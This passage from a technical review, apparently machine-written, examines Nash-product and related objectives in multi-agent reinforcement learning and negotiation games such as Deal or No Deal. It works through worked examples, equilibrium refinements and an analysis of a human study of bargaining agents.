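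| 5–5 for certain | 5, 5 | 25 | 25 |

A search that backs up the Nash product would choose a certain 4–4 over a coin toss between 10–0 and 0–10, although both players would average one point more with the toss. It would also choose an even chance of 8–8 or no deal over a certain 5–5, although both would average one point less. Doubling both scores quadruples the product, so the search can accept a higher risk of failed talks than either player would want. Backing up the square root of the product would fix the second problem, since the gamble would be worth 4 and the certain deal 5. It wouldn't fix the first, because both outcomes of the toss would still be worth zero.

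The same choice arises whenever an agent has several objectives and a non-linear formula for combining them. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent can average the results first and then apply the formula, or apply the formula to each run and then average. The paper suggests the first for a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed, and the second for a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. By the same reasoning, multiplying averages suits two firms that negotiate every week and can take turns winning, while the expected product is easier to defend for a couple dividing their belongings once.

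According to the survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), the choice can also change the set of Nash equilibria, and a game may have no equilibrium if the players apply non-linear functions to their average returns.

Tree search naturally computes the expected product by averaging one number from each simulation. Even the expected product is hard to maximise when rewards arrive throughout a task. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) studies the expected geometric mean, which for two players is the square root of the product. It proves that even approximately maximising this mean is computationally intractable in problems small enough to write out as a table. One complication is that the best action depends on past rewards. If Alice has 6 points and Bob has 2, the next point should go to Bob, because 6 × 3 is more than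 7 × 2. If the scores are reversed, it should go to Alice. Deal or No Deal avoids this complication because all the points arrive at the end.

### Mixing the product with the agent's own payoff

Wang and Wellman trained new policies to maximise

α*u*ᵢ + (1 − α)*u*ᵢ*u*₋ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ is the learner's payoff, *u*₋ᵢ is the other player's, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1, this is the ordinary objective. They also tried three objectives without a product:

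- A welfare objective adds the other player's payoff: α*u*ᵢ + (1 − α)*u*₋ᵢ.
- An equity objective subtracts the gap between the payoffs: α*u*ᵢ − (1 − α)|*u*ᵢ − *u*₋ᵢ|.
- A hostile objective subtracts the other player's payoff: α*u*ᵢ − (1 − α)*u*₋ᵢ.

The first formula is still a Nash product, but with an unusual disagreement point. When α is below 1, it equals

(1 − α) × *u*ᵢ × (*u*₋ᵢ + α ÷ (1 − α)).

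Alice, the learner, has a disagreement payoff of 0, and Bob has one of −α ÷ (1 − α), which is −1 when α is 0.5 and −9 when α is 0.9. Adding Alice's own payoff to the Nash product therefore has the same effect as assuming that Bob would get a negative payoff if the talks failed, which justifies a larger share for Alice.

In the game with two hats, the efficient deals, with Alice's score first, were 6–10, 7–8, 8–6, 9–4 and 10–0. With α at 0.9, Alice's objective is proportional to her score multiplied by the sum of Bob's score and 9. She prefers 8–6, which gives 8 × 15 = 120, compared with 6 × 19 = 114 for 6–10. Bob, using the same formula with the roles swapped, prefers 6–10. Two agents with this objective would therefore still prefer different deals, whereas two agents that maximised the plain product would agree on 6–10.

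The formula also depends on the units of Bob's payoff, because his imaginary fallback is a fixed number of points. If all his points triple, Alice's favourite deal moves from 8–6 to 6–10, although nobody's preferences have changed. Nash's own rule avoids this, since rescaling Bob's payoffs also rescales his disagreement payoff.

The real disagreement payoffs don't appear in the formula. This makes no difference in Deal or No Deal, where both are zero. But if Alice were guaranteed 5 points when talks failed, Nash's rule would pick 8–6 with two hats, while the plain product of scores would still pick 6–10.

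### Better equilibria in a bargaining game

Wang and Wellman tested the objectives in a game similar to Deal or No Deal, except that each player receives a randomly drawn payoff if they fail to agree, and each turn of delay reduces the value of an agreement.

They combined the ordinary, product and welfare objectives with five meta-strategy solvers, and averaged the results over 15 random seeds. They also tried the equity objective with a solver that looks for Nash equilibria. That solver produced these average payoffs at the final equilibria:

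| Response objective | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 4.26 | 4.95 | 9.21 |
| Nash product | 7.82 | 6.11 | 13.93 |
| Welfare | 9.24 | 3.44 | 12.68 |
| Equity | 5.56 | 5.83 | 11.39 |

The product objective raised the total by 51% and made both players better off. The welfare objective raised it by 38%, but player 2 ended up with 1.5 points less than under the ordinary objective. Nash's rule should discourage this kind of result, because a product falls quickly when one side's share becomes small.

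The product objective didn't equalise the payoffs. Player 1 gained 3.6 points from the change and player 2 only 1.2. Player 1 did better in every equilibrium that came from the product or welfare objective, which Wang and Wellman interpret as an advantage of moving first. Garrido-Merchán argues that training can't remove this advantage, because it comes from the rules of the negotiation.

The improvement didn't depend on a lucky choice of equilibrium. The equilibria from the product and welfare objectives clustered on the frontier of all the equilibria found, while those from other methods were scattered. The average total under the welfare objective, 12.68, was also higher than that of the best pair of policies from any run with the ordinary objective.

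Regularised replicator dynamics, a solver meant to prevent overfitting to one equilibrium, beat the Nash solver when policies maximised their own payoff but did worse than it with the product objective. Wang and Wellman suspect that the extra regularisation became unnecessary once the objective was already moving policies away from ordinary best responses.

With the Nash solver, the welfare objective worked best at α = 0.8, where the other player's payoff counts a quarter as much as the learner's own. Raising the other player's weight until both payoffs counted equally led to a lower total, even though that objective maximises the total directly.

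### Why the result can still be a Nash equilibrium

Wang and Wellman used DQN to train selfish deviations from a policy that gives weight to its opponent's payoff, and found gains of only about 0.01 points. This is small given that such a policy should give up some of its own points. The figure is a lower bound on the possible gain, since DQN may have missed better deviations.

Wang and Wellman give two reasons why the outcome can be so stable. If α is close to 1, each new policy is nearly a best response, so the loop can converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. (They write that a small α has this effect, but in their formulas the learner's own payoff dominates when α is large.)

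Their second reason applies more widely. The response objective only determines which policies enter the pool. The solver then looks for an equilibrium using the players' actual payoffs, so the loop succeeds if the pool contains an equilibrium of the full game, whatever objective its policies were trained on.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob can each be candid about their values or bluff:

| | Bob is candid | Bob bluffs |
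|---|---|---|
| **Alice is candid** | 7, 7 | 3, 6 |
| **Alice bluffs** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the pool starts with only bluffing policies, ordinary training never adds a candid one, because being candid with a bluffer lowers Alice's score from 4 to 3. With the product objective and α at 0.5, being candid is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 18 = 10.5 and bluffing is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10, so both players add a candid policy to the pool. The solver can now find the equilibrium in which both are candid and score 7. Selfish players would stay in it, because bluffing against a candid partner earns only 6.

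The method can't create a cooperative equilibrium where none exists. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the product objective rewards cooperating with a cooperator whenever α is below about 0.82. But if defection is also in the pool, a Nash solver still returns mutual defection.

Wang and Wellman show that changing the solver as well as the objective can lead to an outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium. They set α to 0 in the welfare objective, so that each policy maximises only the other player's payoff, and have the solver look for a Berge equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player would score more if the other changed strategy. In the Traveler's dilemma, for example, the loop then stops with both players naming 5.

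Caring only about the other player can also leave both players worse off. In another of their examples, each player chooses −1 or 1 and receives the other's number minus five times their own. Both choose 1 at the Berge equilibrium and lose 4 points each, whereas at the Nash equilibrium both choose −1 and gain 4 each.

### Attackers and defenders

Wang and Wellman also tested the objectives in a computer security game. An attacker tries to reach a goal by taking over a chain of machines in a network, while a defender chooses which machines to protect. Each player's actions reduce that player's own payoff. The network has 100 machines, so the defender has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets to protect, and they restricted the analysis to 125 trained strategies.

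| Response objective | Defender | Attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −56.67 | 27.50 | −29.17 |
| Nash product | −29.19 | 47.68 | 18.49 |
| Welfare | −13.43 | 53.43 | 40.00 |
| Hostile | −84.91 | 84.98 | 0.07 |

The product and welfare objectives helped both players, probably because they wasted less on costly actions. But even the hostile objective produced a higher total payoff than the ordinary one, so a higher total isn't good evidence that an objective made the players cooperate.

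The product is also hard to interpret here because the defender's payoffs are negative. With α at 0.5 and the defender at −29.19, the attacker's objective is its own payoff multiplied by about −14. As the formula is written, the attacker would therefore raise its objective by lowering its own payoff. Nash's rule avoids this by measuring gains from a disagreement point that lies below both players' payoffs. The security game is therefore evidence that changing the objective can lead to better equilibria, but it is only weak evidence about bargaining.

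### Newer agents trained on a Nash product

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, put the product into the goal of agents that act over many steps. Each agent maximises

log *V*ᵢ + α × (the sum of log *V*ⱼ over all other agents),

where *V* is an agent's expected total reward from the starting position. For two players, this is equivalent to maximising *V*₁ × *V*₂^α for the first and *V*₂ × *V*₁^α for the second. These are weighted Nash products of expected rewards, so the covariance problem doesn't arise between runs that start from the same position. Multiplying anyone's rewards by a constant only adds a constant to the sum of logarithms, so the choice of units doesn't matter either.

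During training, the method divides each action's effect on an agent's reward by that agent's expected total. An extra point for an agent that expects 2 therefore counts five times as much as one for an agent that expects 10.

Xu and colleagues also calculated how much altruism makes mutual cooperation stable in a social dilemma. If *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector, then α must be at least

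log(*T* ÷ *R*) ÷ log(*R* ÷ *S*).

The formula requires positive payoffs, but *S* was 0 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Adding 1 to every payoff gives *T* = 6, *R* = 4 and *S* = 1, so the threshold is 0.29. Adding 10 instead raises the threshold to 0.55. The agents' behaviour therefore still depends on which payoff the designer treats as zero, just as Nash's solution depends on the disagreement point.

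The test environment was Clean Up, where seven agents earn rewards by picking apples. Apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted, but an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. When every agent gave full weight to the others, the product objective led to about 120 apples per game by the end of training, compared with about 40 for agents that maximised the total. When agents maximised the total, two picked apples while the other five cleaned the river or did nothing.

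Agents that aim for the highest total should not end up with a lower total than agents with another goal, so this difference must come from how well they learned. Xu and colleagues suggest that each agent in the welfare group was rewarded, regardless of its own actions, for apples that others picked, which made it hard to learn which actions helped. Dividing by expected rewards reduced this effect. Some selfishness also helped. With the more stable of their two training methods, α = 0.7 gave the most apples and α = 1 the fewest.

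The experiment covers one game with short episodes, and Xu and colleagues have no proof that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium. They also say that apples grew back so fast that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, so they have not yet tested the method under real scarcity.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) both multiply expected rewards, as Nash's rule requires. *FairDICE* (2025), which learns from recorded data, has a parameter that ranges from maximising the total to helping the worst-off objective, and one setting gives the Nash product.

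*Incentive-Aligned Vehicle-to-Vehicle Energy Trading via Nash-Integrated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains electric cars to trade power and penalises prices far from the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. The midpoint maximises (bid − price) × (price − ask), so it is the Nash solution if the bid and ask match the traders' private values. But the formula uses submitted bids, so a buyer who bids low also lowers the price that counts as fair.

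Language models can be trained to negotiate without a shared goal of this kind. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), the seller's reward is its own payoff from the deal, or a fixed penalty if there is no deal. This gives the seller a reason to reach an agreement, but not to care how much the buyer gains from it.

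## What other targets and policies have been tried in negotiation games?

None of the four agents that Li and colleagues chose to play against people had trained against a Nash bargaining target. Three had trained against a maximum-Gini equilibrium, which spreads probability over the pairs of policies as evenly as the players' incentives allow, and the fourth had trained against the uniform mixture.

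### The most even equilibrium

A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so a solver needs a rule for choosing one. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* proposed choosing the one with the highest Gini impurity. If μ lists the probabilities that a lottery gives to the cells of the payoff table, its Gini impurity is

1 − μᵀμ = 1 − (μ₁² + μ₂² + μ₃² + …).

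This is the probability that two independent draws from the lottery land on different cells. It is 0 when one cell has all the weight, and 1 − 1/*k* when *k* cells share the weight equally. Here are some possible targets for the hat dispute:

| Target | Gini impurity | Chance of no deal | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10–3 | 0 | 0% | 10, 3 |
| Coin toss between 10–3 and 3–10 | 0.5 | 0% | 6.5, 6.5 |
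| Nash bargaining, one third on each cell with a deal | 0.667 | 0% | 6.5, 6.5 |
| Maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium | 0.749 | 25% | 4.9, 4.9 |
| Uniform | 0.75 | 25% | 4.9, 4.9 |

The uniform lottery narrowly fails to be an equilibrium, because a player told to yield would average 5 points by holding out and 4.75 by obeying. Cutting the chance that both players yield from 25% to 22.5%, and moving most of the difference to the two lopsided deals, removes the incentive to hold out.

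The maximum-Gini lottery would be a terrible agreement, since a quarter of negotiations would collapse, but it works better as a set of training opponents. Bob holds out 51% of the time, so Alice averages 4.7 points by yielding, 4.9 by holding out and 6.4 by probing. Probing beats her next best option by 1.5 points, compared with 1 point against the Nash bargaining lottery in the table.

The incentive condition can also leave few joint strategies to choose from. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, so it is also the maximum-Gini target, with a Gini impurity of 0.

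Shannon entropy, the best-known measure of evenness, would serve the same purpose as Gini impurity, but maximising it is slow in large games. Gini impurity is quadratic and the equilibrium conditions are linear, so standard quadratic-programming software can find the unique solution. As with Nash's rule, tripling all of one player's points doesn't change the result.

A looser version lets players gain up to ε by disobeying. As ε rises, the lottery becomes more even, and in the hat dispute it becomes uniform at ε = 0.125. The uniform solver is therefore the extreme case of this version.

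### What a broad target does for an agent's beliefs

An agent that searches during play uses the target as its prior over opponents. Suppose the pool has 20 policies, Bob follows one of them, and each of his offers is three times as likely under that policy as under any other. If the target assigns 5% to every policy, Alice's belief in the right one reaches 59% after three offers and 93% after five. If the target assigns only 0.1% to the right policy, her belief in it is still only 20% after his fifth and last offer. A narrow target that favoured the right policy would let her identify it faster than either of these, but the designer can't know which policy a stranger will resemble.

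A broader target also gives GenBR's generative model a wider range of offers to learn from, because the model trains only on games against that target.

Li and colleagues suggest that a broad prior may be one reason why their fairest agent adapted to many kinds of partner. Their other candidate is the Nash product in its search. The four agents differed as follows:

| Chosen as | Training target | Search backed up | Searched during play? |
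|---|---|---|---|
| Most competitive | Maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium | Inequity aversion | No |
| Most competitive | Maximum-Gini coarse correlated equilibrium | Own payoff | No |
| Most cooperative | Uniform | Nash product | Yes |
| Fairest | Maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium | Nash product | Yes |

(One passage in their appendix says that four of the agents used maximum-Gini targets, but their own list gives three.)

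The argument about beliefs can't explain why the two competitive agents succeeded, because neither updated a belief about its opponent during play. If the broad target helped them, it did so through training.

To choose the agents, Li and colleagues simulated games between every pair of 113 candidates, 112 from PSRO and one trained by self-play. They ranked competitiveness by each candidate's payoff against an equilibrium mixture of the others. They repeated the analysis for cooperation, using the pair's total score or Nash product as the payoff, and for fairness, using the negative of the gap between their scores.

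The absence of Nash bargaining targets among the four winners is weak evidence against them. Four of the 16 solvers used the Nash bargaining solution, so if the solver made no difference and every solver were equally common among the candidates, there would still be about a 32% chance that none of the winners had a bargaining target. Only two of the 16 solvers used Gini impurity, yet they supplied three of the four winners. Under the same assumptions, the chance of their supplying at least three is under 1%. This is harder to attribute to luck, although three wins for any other kind of solver would have looked just as striking. The Nash product itself survived the selection as a quantity for the search to maximise.

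### Threats that nobody would carry out

All of these solvers use a table of average scores, which leaves out the order of moves. Suppose Alice makes the last proposal in the hat dispute. She can ask for the hat or offer it to Bob, and Bob then accepts or refuses.

| | Bob accepts anything | Bob insists on the hat |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice asks for the hat** | 10, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice offers the hat** | 3, 10 | 3, 10 |

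The table has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, Alice asks for the hat and Bob accepts. In the other, Alice gives up the hat because Bob threatens to refuse if she asks for it. But once she has asked, Bob gets 3 points if he accepts and none if he refuses, so he would be foolish to carry out his threat. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Rubinstein used in his haggling game, excludes the second outcome because it requires sensible play in every subgame. A solver can apply this test only if the empirical game records who moves when.

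In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) represent the empirical game as a tree whose branches are trained policies. At each decision point, a player picks a policy and follows it until their next decision point. The tree leaves out most of what the players observe, but the policies can still use those observations.

Each round of training begins like ordinary PSRO, with a new best response for each player. The program then estimates the new policy's gain at each information state in the tree, multiplied by the probability of reaching that state. It adds the policy at *M* of these states, chosen at random but favouring the largest gains. Adding it everywhere would produce a tree with 3,000 to 4,000 information states after only five rounds.

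To find a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the solver starts with the subgames nearest the end, fixes their solutions, and works backwards to the start. An ordinary Nash solver doesn't find these equilibria by chance. In the bargaining game below, players could gain much more by changing strategy in some subgame under its solutions than under the subgame-perfect solver's, so Konicki and colleagues plotted the two solvers' results on scales that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

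### A bargaining game with outside offers

Their bargaining game resembles Deal or No Deal. There are 5 to 7 items, worth 10 points in total to each player, and each player gets up to five turns. Each player has a private outside offer, a set of items that they receive if the talks fail. When making a proposal, a player may also reveal whether their outside offer is worth more than 5 points. Players can walk away, and each round of delay reduces the payoff by 1%.

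Konicki and colleagues compared subgame-perfect and Nash equilibria as training targets, running 25 trials for each setting with at most 30 rounds of training. They measured NashConv in the full game. As Wang and colleagues recommend, they scored the runs from both solvers with the same evaluation solver.

Keeping the tree helped with every target tested. Even with *M* = 1, the method beat ordinary PSRO. The best results came from *M* = 4 and *M* = 8. Larger values spread a fixed number of simulations over too many branches, so each payoff estimate became less accurate.

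NashConv fell faster with the subgame-perfect target at *M* = 4 and *M* = 8. When scored with a Nash solver, the differences were statistically significant at both settings (p = 0.007 and p = 0.006, respectively). When scored with the subgame-perfect solver, Konicki and colleagues report a significant difference only at *M* = 8 (p = 0.021). Results at other values of *M* were less consistent. They suspect that equilibria with empty threats are especially easy to exploit in the full game, which would make them poor targets for finding new policies.

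The experiment is a real test on a mixed-motive game, but it used no bargaining criterion. It compared stability, and the results don't show whether the refined target led to higher total scores or fairer deals. Rubinstein's link between subgame perfection and the Nash bargaining solution doesn't answer that question either, because it holds only for very patient players with no deadline.

### When hidden information matters

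Subgame perfection rules out almost no Nash equilibria in Deal or No Deal. A subgame can start only where the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far, and almost no point inside a negotiation qualifies because the other side's values stay secret.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends subgame perfection to games with hidden information. It specifies the players' beliefs as well as their strategies, and requires each decision to be the best one under the beliefs held at that point. Suppose Bob doesn't know whether Alice's outside offer is high or low, and threatens to refuse a deal worth 3 points to him when his own outside offer is worth 1. No subgame starts at his decision, so subgame perfection can't exclude the threat. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes it because refusing is worse for Bob whatever he believes about Alice's offer.

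In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, but the rule is undefined after a move that has zero probability under the strategies. GenBR has the same problem when a player makes an offer that no policy in its pool would make. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, handle such moves by ranking the possible histories by plausibility and giving equal probability to the most plausible ones.

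They prove that their algorithm converges in two-player zero-sum games. For general-sum games, their evidence is encouraging but only experimental. On about 2,000 empirical games with payoffs of around 10 points, the most a player could gain by changing one decision averaged about 0.01 points.

The new equilibrium, however, made little difference to bargaining when used as a training target. Over 25 trials per setting, the Nash target did slightly better at *M* = 4 and the perfect Bayesian target slightly better at *M* = 8. The new target had a clearer advantage in a general-sum version of the card game Goofspiel, though with only five trials per setting. In each round of that game, the second player has to move without seeing the first player's latest move.

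Konicki and colleagues think the difference comes from how long information stays hidden. In their bargaining game, the uncertainty is about the outside offers, and it shrinks once players start revealing them. In much of the tree, the player to move then knows the whole history, so beliefs make little difference. By that reasoning, the refinement could matter more in Deal or No Deal, where players never reveal their values directly, but these experiments did not test it there.

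### Policies written as code

Li and colleagues warn that their agents' strategies can be unpredictable and hard to explain. When a neural network refuses an offer, its user gets no explanation. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write each policy as a commented Python program.

The method still uses the PSRO loop. In each round, the language model receives the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents in the current target or a summary of how they play, then writes a program meant to beat them. In one variant, the system tests the program and asks for new versions until one stops losing, up to a limit of ten. Another variant uses AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model modify the best programs so far.

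Hennes and colleagues tested the method on two games. In the first, it played 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against each of 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. The best-balanced variant won by 160 points on average and lost by 38 to its toughest opponent. Ordinary PSRO with neural networks lost by 109 on average and by 423 at worst.

The second was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents, one of which played a near-perfect equilibrium strategy. Programs from AlphaEvolve won 49 points on average and lost 4 to the equilibrium player. The equilibrium strategy never lost in expectation but won only 40 on average, because it doesn't take advantage of weak opponents.

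The strongest programs contain explicit opponent models. One poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses that to decide whether to bluff. A rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors at once and relies on those that have recently been right. Information about the opponents also mattered when the language model wrote the code. Without it, programs still beat the 43 competitors by 135 points on average, but lost by 614 to the toughest.

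Both games are zero-sum, so the study used no bargaining criterion. The method could in principle score programs by the Nash product in a negotiation game, but the language model would have to write code that infers what the other side values. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, so they probably understate how well current models would do.

Hennes and colleagues also describe earlier work that comes closer to negotiation. Gemp and colleagues (2024) modelled negotiations and debates in ordinary language as games, applied solvers including PSRO, and turned the solutions into strategic instructions for a language model. They aimed to make the model's side of the conversation more rational and harder to exploit.

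### Solvers written by language models

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues also used the coding system AlphaEvolve to write new solvers. AlphaEvolve started from a uniform solver and kept changes that reduced how much players could gain by deviating in four training games.

The simplified version of its best solver does almost the opposite of a maximum-Gini target. It subtracts the average payoff of all the policies in the pool from each policy's payoff, adds up these differences over many steps, and gives weight only to policies whose total is positive. In the hat dispute, this rule ignores Bob's payoff when setting Alice's weights. Holding out does slightly better for Alice than yielding against an even mixture, so the first step moves all her weight to holding out. If Bob does the same, only later steps can correct this.

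The 18 games, four for training and 14 for testing, were versions of poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, Blotto and Battleship. Some versions of Battleship are not zero-sum, because the owner of a sunk ship can lose more than the attacker gains, but players have nothing to negotiate over in any of the games. The search used no bargaining criterion. Extending it to Deal or No Deal would take more than a new scoring rule, because the researchers calculated exactly how much players could gain by deviating. This limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 information states, and Deal or No Deal has trillions.

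### A negotiation between cultures

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied PSRO to a mixed-motive problem in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*. They fine-tuned language models on survey answers from eight countries, then had pairs of them negotiate over 457 contentious topics.

Each side starts with a few written guidelines that express its core values. In every round, the program computes a Nash equilibrium over the two sets of guidelines, and each model proposes new ones in response to the other side's current mixture. The talks end when no proposal would raise either side's utility. A guideline scores higher if it resembles the side's original position (weight 5), resembles what the other side is now proposing (weight 5), and doesn't repeat earlier proposals (weight 2). Both sides therefore benefit from moving closer together, but each would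 prefer that the other make the concessions.

Zhang and colleagues say the method guarantees fairness in theory. A Nash equilibrium alone can't guarantee fairness, since the 10–3 deal in the hat dispute is also an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues don't use the Nash bargaining solution. Their utilities have no disagreement point, so to use it they would first need to decide what each side gets if the talks fail.

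Zhang and colleagues' method scored 84% on a measure of mutual acceptance, compared with about 40% for both a debate and a simpler exchange of revised answers. This figure is hard to interpret because the formula divides the gap between the two models after negotiation by the gap before it. A higher score should therefore mean that less of the gap has closed, yet the paper treats higher as better. On a second, clearer measure, the models kept 56% of their original value judgements, compared with 50% under the alternatives. When the American and Thai models negotiated, the outcomes were roughly the same distance from both starting positions, while debate tended to pull them towards the American side.

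## How do the agents bargain with people?

Li and colleagues tested five agents in games of Deal or No Deal with people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays participants to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person to play either other people or the agents. In the final sample of 346 people, 217 played each other and 129 played agents. The games between people provide a standard for judging the agents.

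### Five games at ten cents a point

Participants read a tutorial and took a four-question test on the rules, and the 71% who passed went on to play five games. In the human group, people played in sets of six, and each faced the other five once. In the agent group, each person played each of the five agents once, in random order. Participants earned $2.50 plus 10 cents for every point. Each game had a 120-second time limit in addition to the usual ten-turn limit.

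Four of the agents came from the 112 that Li and colleagues had trained with PSRO. These four won the simulated tournaments for competitiveness, cooperation and fairness. The fifth was a DQN agent that had learned by playing itself, without search or a pool of past policies. Li and colleagues chose it as the best of several kinds of self-play learner, and it also ranked near the top for competitiveness.

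People who played each other averaged 6.93 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.72 to 7.14. They reached a deal in 482 of 483 games (99.8%), compared with 526 of 547 games (96.2%) between people and agents. The table gives each agent's design and results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Agent | Training target | Search backed up | Method of play | Agent's points | People's points | Average per player |
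|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Itself | No search | One network | 6.50 (5.93–7.06) | 5.86 (5.37–6.40) | 6.18 (5.82–6.56) |
| Competitive 1 | Maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium | Inequity aversion | Self-posterior sampling | 5.49 (4.87–6.11) | 5.14 (4.56–5.63) | 5.30 (4.93–5.76) |
| Competitive 2 | Maximum-Gini coarse correlated equilibrium | Own payoff | Self-posterior sampling | 5.54 (4.96–6.10) | 6.00 (5.49–6.55) | 5.76 (5.33–6.12) |
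| Cooperative | Uniform | Nash product | Search during play | 6.17 (5.66–6.64) | 6.71 (6.23–7.20) | 6.44 (6.11–6.75) |
| Fair | Maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium | Nash product | Search during play | 5.98 (5.44–6.49) | 7.39 (6.89–7.87) | 6.69 (6.34–7.01) |

In a closely related version of the game, the highest possible average is 7.5 points per player, according to *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024). By that measure, people bargaining with each other earned about 92% of the available points, which leaves an agent little room to improve on them.

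### Who benefits from the Fair agent?

The Fair agent came closest to matching the scores in games between people. Its games averaged 6.69 points per player, 0.24 less than games between people. Li and colleagues describe the two as comparable, and the intervals overlap. However, a rough calculation from the interval widths gives a range for the true difference from 0.16 points in the agent's favour to 0.64 points against it, so there could still be a noticeable loss. The Cooperative agent's shortfall of 0.49 points is too large to attribute easily to chance.

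Most of the benefit of bargaining with the Fair agent went to the people. They averaged 7.39 points, more than people earned from each other, although that difference could be chance. The agent averaged 5.98, which by the same rough calculation is 0.4 to 1.5 points less than a person earned from another person. Someone who sent the Fair agent to bargain for them would therefore have done worse, on average, than the participants who bargained for themselves.

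The agent's name is also misleading here. It ranked first for fairness in the simulated tournament because its scores stayed close to those of other agents, but with people it had the widest score gap of the five agents, at 1.41 points. One likely reason is that the Nash product doesn't depend on which side gets the larger share, so maximizing it doesn't make the agent resist a person who insists on the larger share.

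The simulated ranking for competitiveness didn't carry over to people either. Competitive 1 and Competitive 2 earned the least of all the agents, at about 5.5 points each. DQN earned the most, at 6.50, but people earned 6.93 when they played one another. Li and colleagues say that DQN got its high score by aggressively reducing people's scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because people scored even less against Competitive 1, which earned about a point less than DQN. DQN wasted fewer points than Competitive 1, and both sides scored more.

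### From playing copies to playing people

Li and colleagues also compared the agents by their Nash bargaining score, the product of the two sides' average points. They calculated it for each agent's games against a copy of itself and for its games with people.

| Agent | With its own copy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 23.48 | 38.12 |
| Competitive 1 | 24.70 | 28.10 |
| Competitive 2 | 25.44 | 33.13 |
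| Cooperative | 44.51 | 41.35 |
| Fair | 42.56 | 44.23 |

(For Competitive 2, the text of the paper gives 28.10 with people, while its table gives 33.13. The table must be right, because 6.00 × 5.54 is about 33.2. The text seems to repeat the figure for Competitive 1.)

Two copies of DQN playing each other averaged 4.85 points each. DQN's score was more than 60% higher with people, even though it had trained only against itself. People evidently found deals with DQN that a second DQN did not, so the increase reflects people's flexibility as much as the agent's.

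The Cooperative agent scored lower with people than with its own copy, and Li and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to conventions that only other agents follow. The Fair agent scored slightly higher with people, and they describe it as adaptive. Both changes are small enough to be noise. Squaring the ends of the interval for the average points per player gives a range of about 37 to 46 for the Cooperative agent and 40 to 49 for the Fair agent, and each range includes the agent's score with its own copy. The Fair agent itself averaged 6.52 points with its copy but 5.98 with people, so the product rose only because people gained more than the agent lost.

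*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* reports in its abstract that the best agents matched the Nash bargaining score of people playing each other. If both sides average 6.93 points, that score is 6.93 × 6.93, or about 48. The Fair agent scored 44.23, which is 8% lower. An uneven split explains little of the gap, since two players who each averaged 6.69 points would score only 44.8.

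### The games that ran out of time

Li and colleagues left out games that reached the 120-second limit before the players had made a deal or used all their turns. This happened in 15.2% of games with agents and 6.3% of games between people. Each of 129 people played five games with agents, so the results leave out 98 of those 645 games.

To imitate a person's pace, the agents waited for a random period, ten seconds on average, before each move. Over five turns, these waits take up 50 of the 120 seconds, leaving the person about 14 seconds per move. Long negotiations were the most likely to time out, so excluding games that timed out probably removed many of those in which the two sides found it hardest to agree.

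If timed-out games count as failures, the deal rate falls to about 94% between people and 82% with agents. The effect on each agent's points depends on how many of its games timed out, but Li and colleagues give only the overall time-out rate. If a timed-out game is worth zero to both sides, the average between people falls from 6.93 to about 6.5. The Fair agent's average falls from 6.69 to about 5.7 if its games timed out at the overall rate, but stays at 6.69, above the human average, if none did. The claim that the Fair agent matched people therefore holds only if unfinished games are left out or the agent had few of them.

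Some exclusion was reasonable because someone who would have agreed ten seconds later had not rejected the deal. A longer time limit would have avoided the problem.

### What made the Fair and Cooperative agents different?

The two agents that backed up the Nash product had the highest averages per player, but they were also the only two that kept searching during the games. The better results could come from the Nash product, from search during play, or from the combination.

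Separating these explanations would require at least two more agents. One would back up its own payoff and search during play, and the other would back up the Nash product but play without searching. The 16 solvers, four backed-up values and two ways of extracting the final agent give 128 possible combinations. Li and colleagues trained 112 agents, so their pool probably included agents like these. But each person could play only five games on their system, and they used those games to compare the tournament winners.

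The Cooperative and Fair agents differ only in their training target, so comparing them better isolates the target's effect. The maximum-Gini target yielded 0.25 more points per player than uniform weighting, but the intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence that the target mattered.

None of the five agents had trained against a Nash bargaining target, so the study's evidence for Nash bargaining concerns only the value that the search backs up.

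### Changing the reward and the training partner separately

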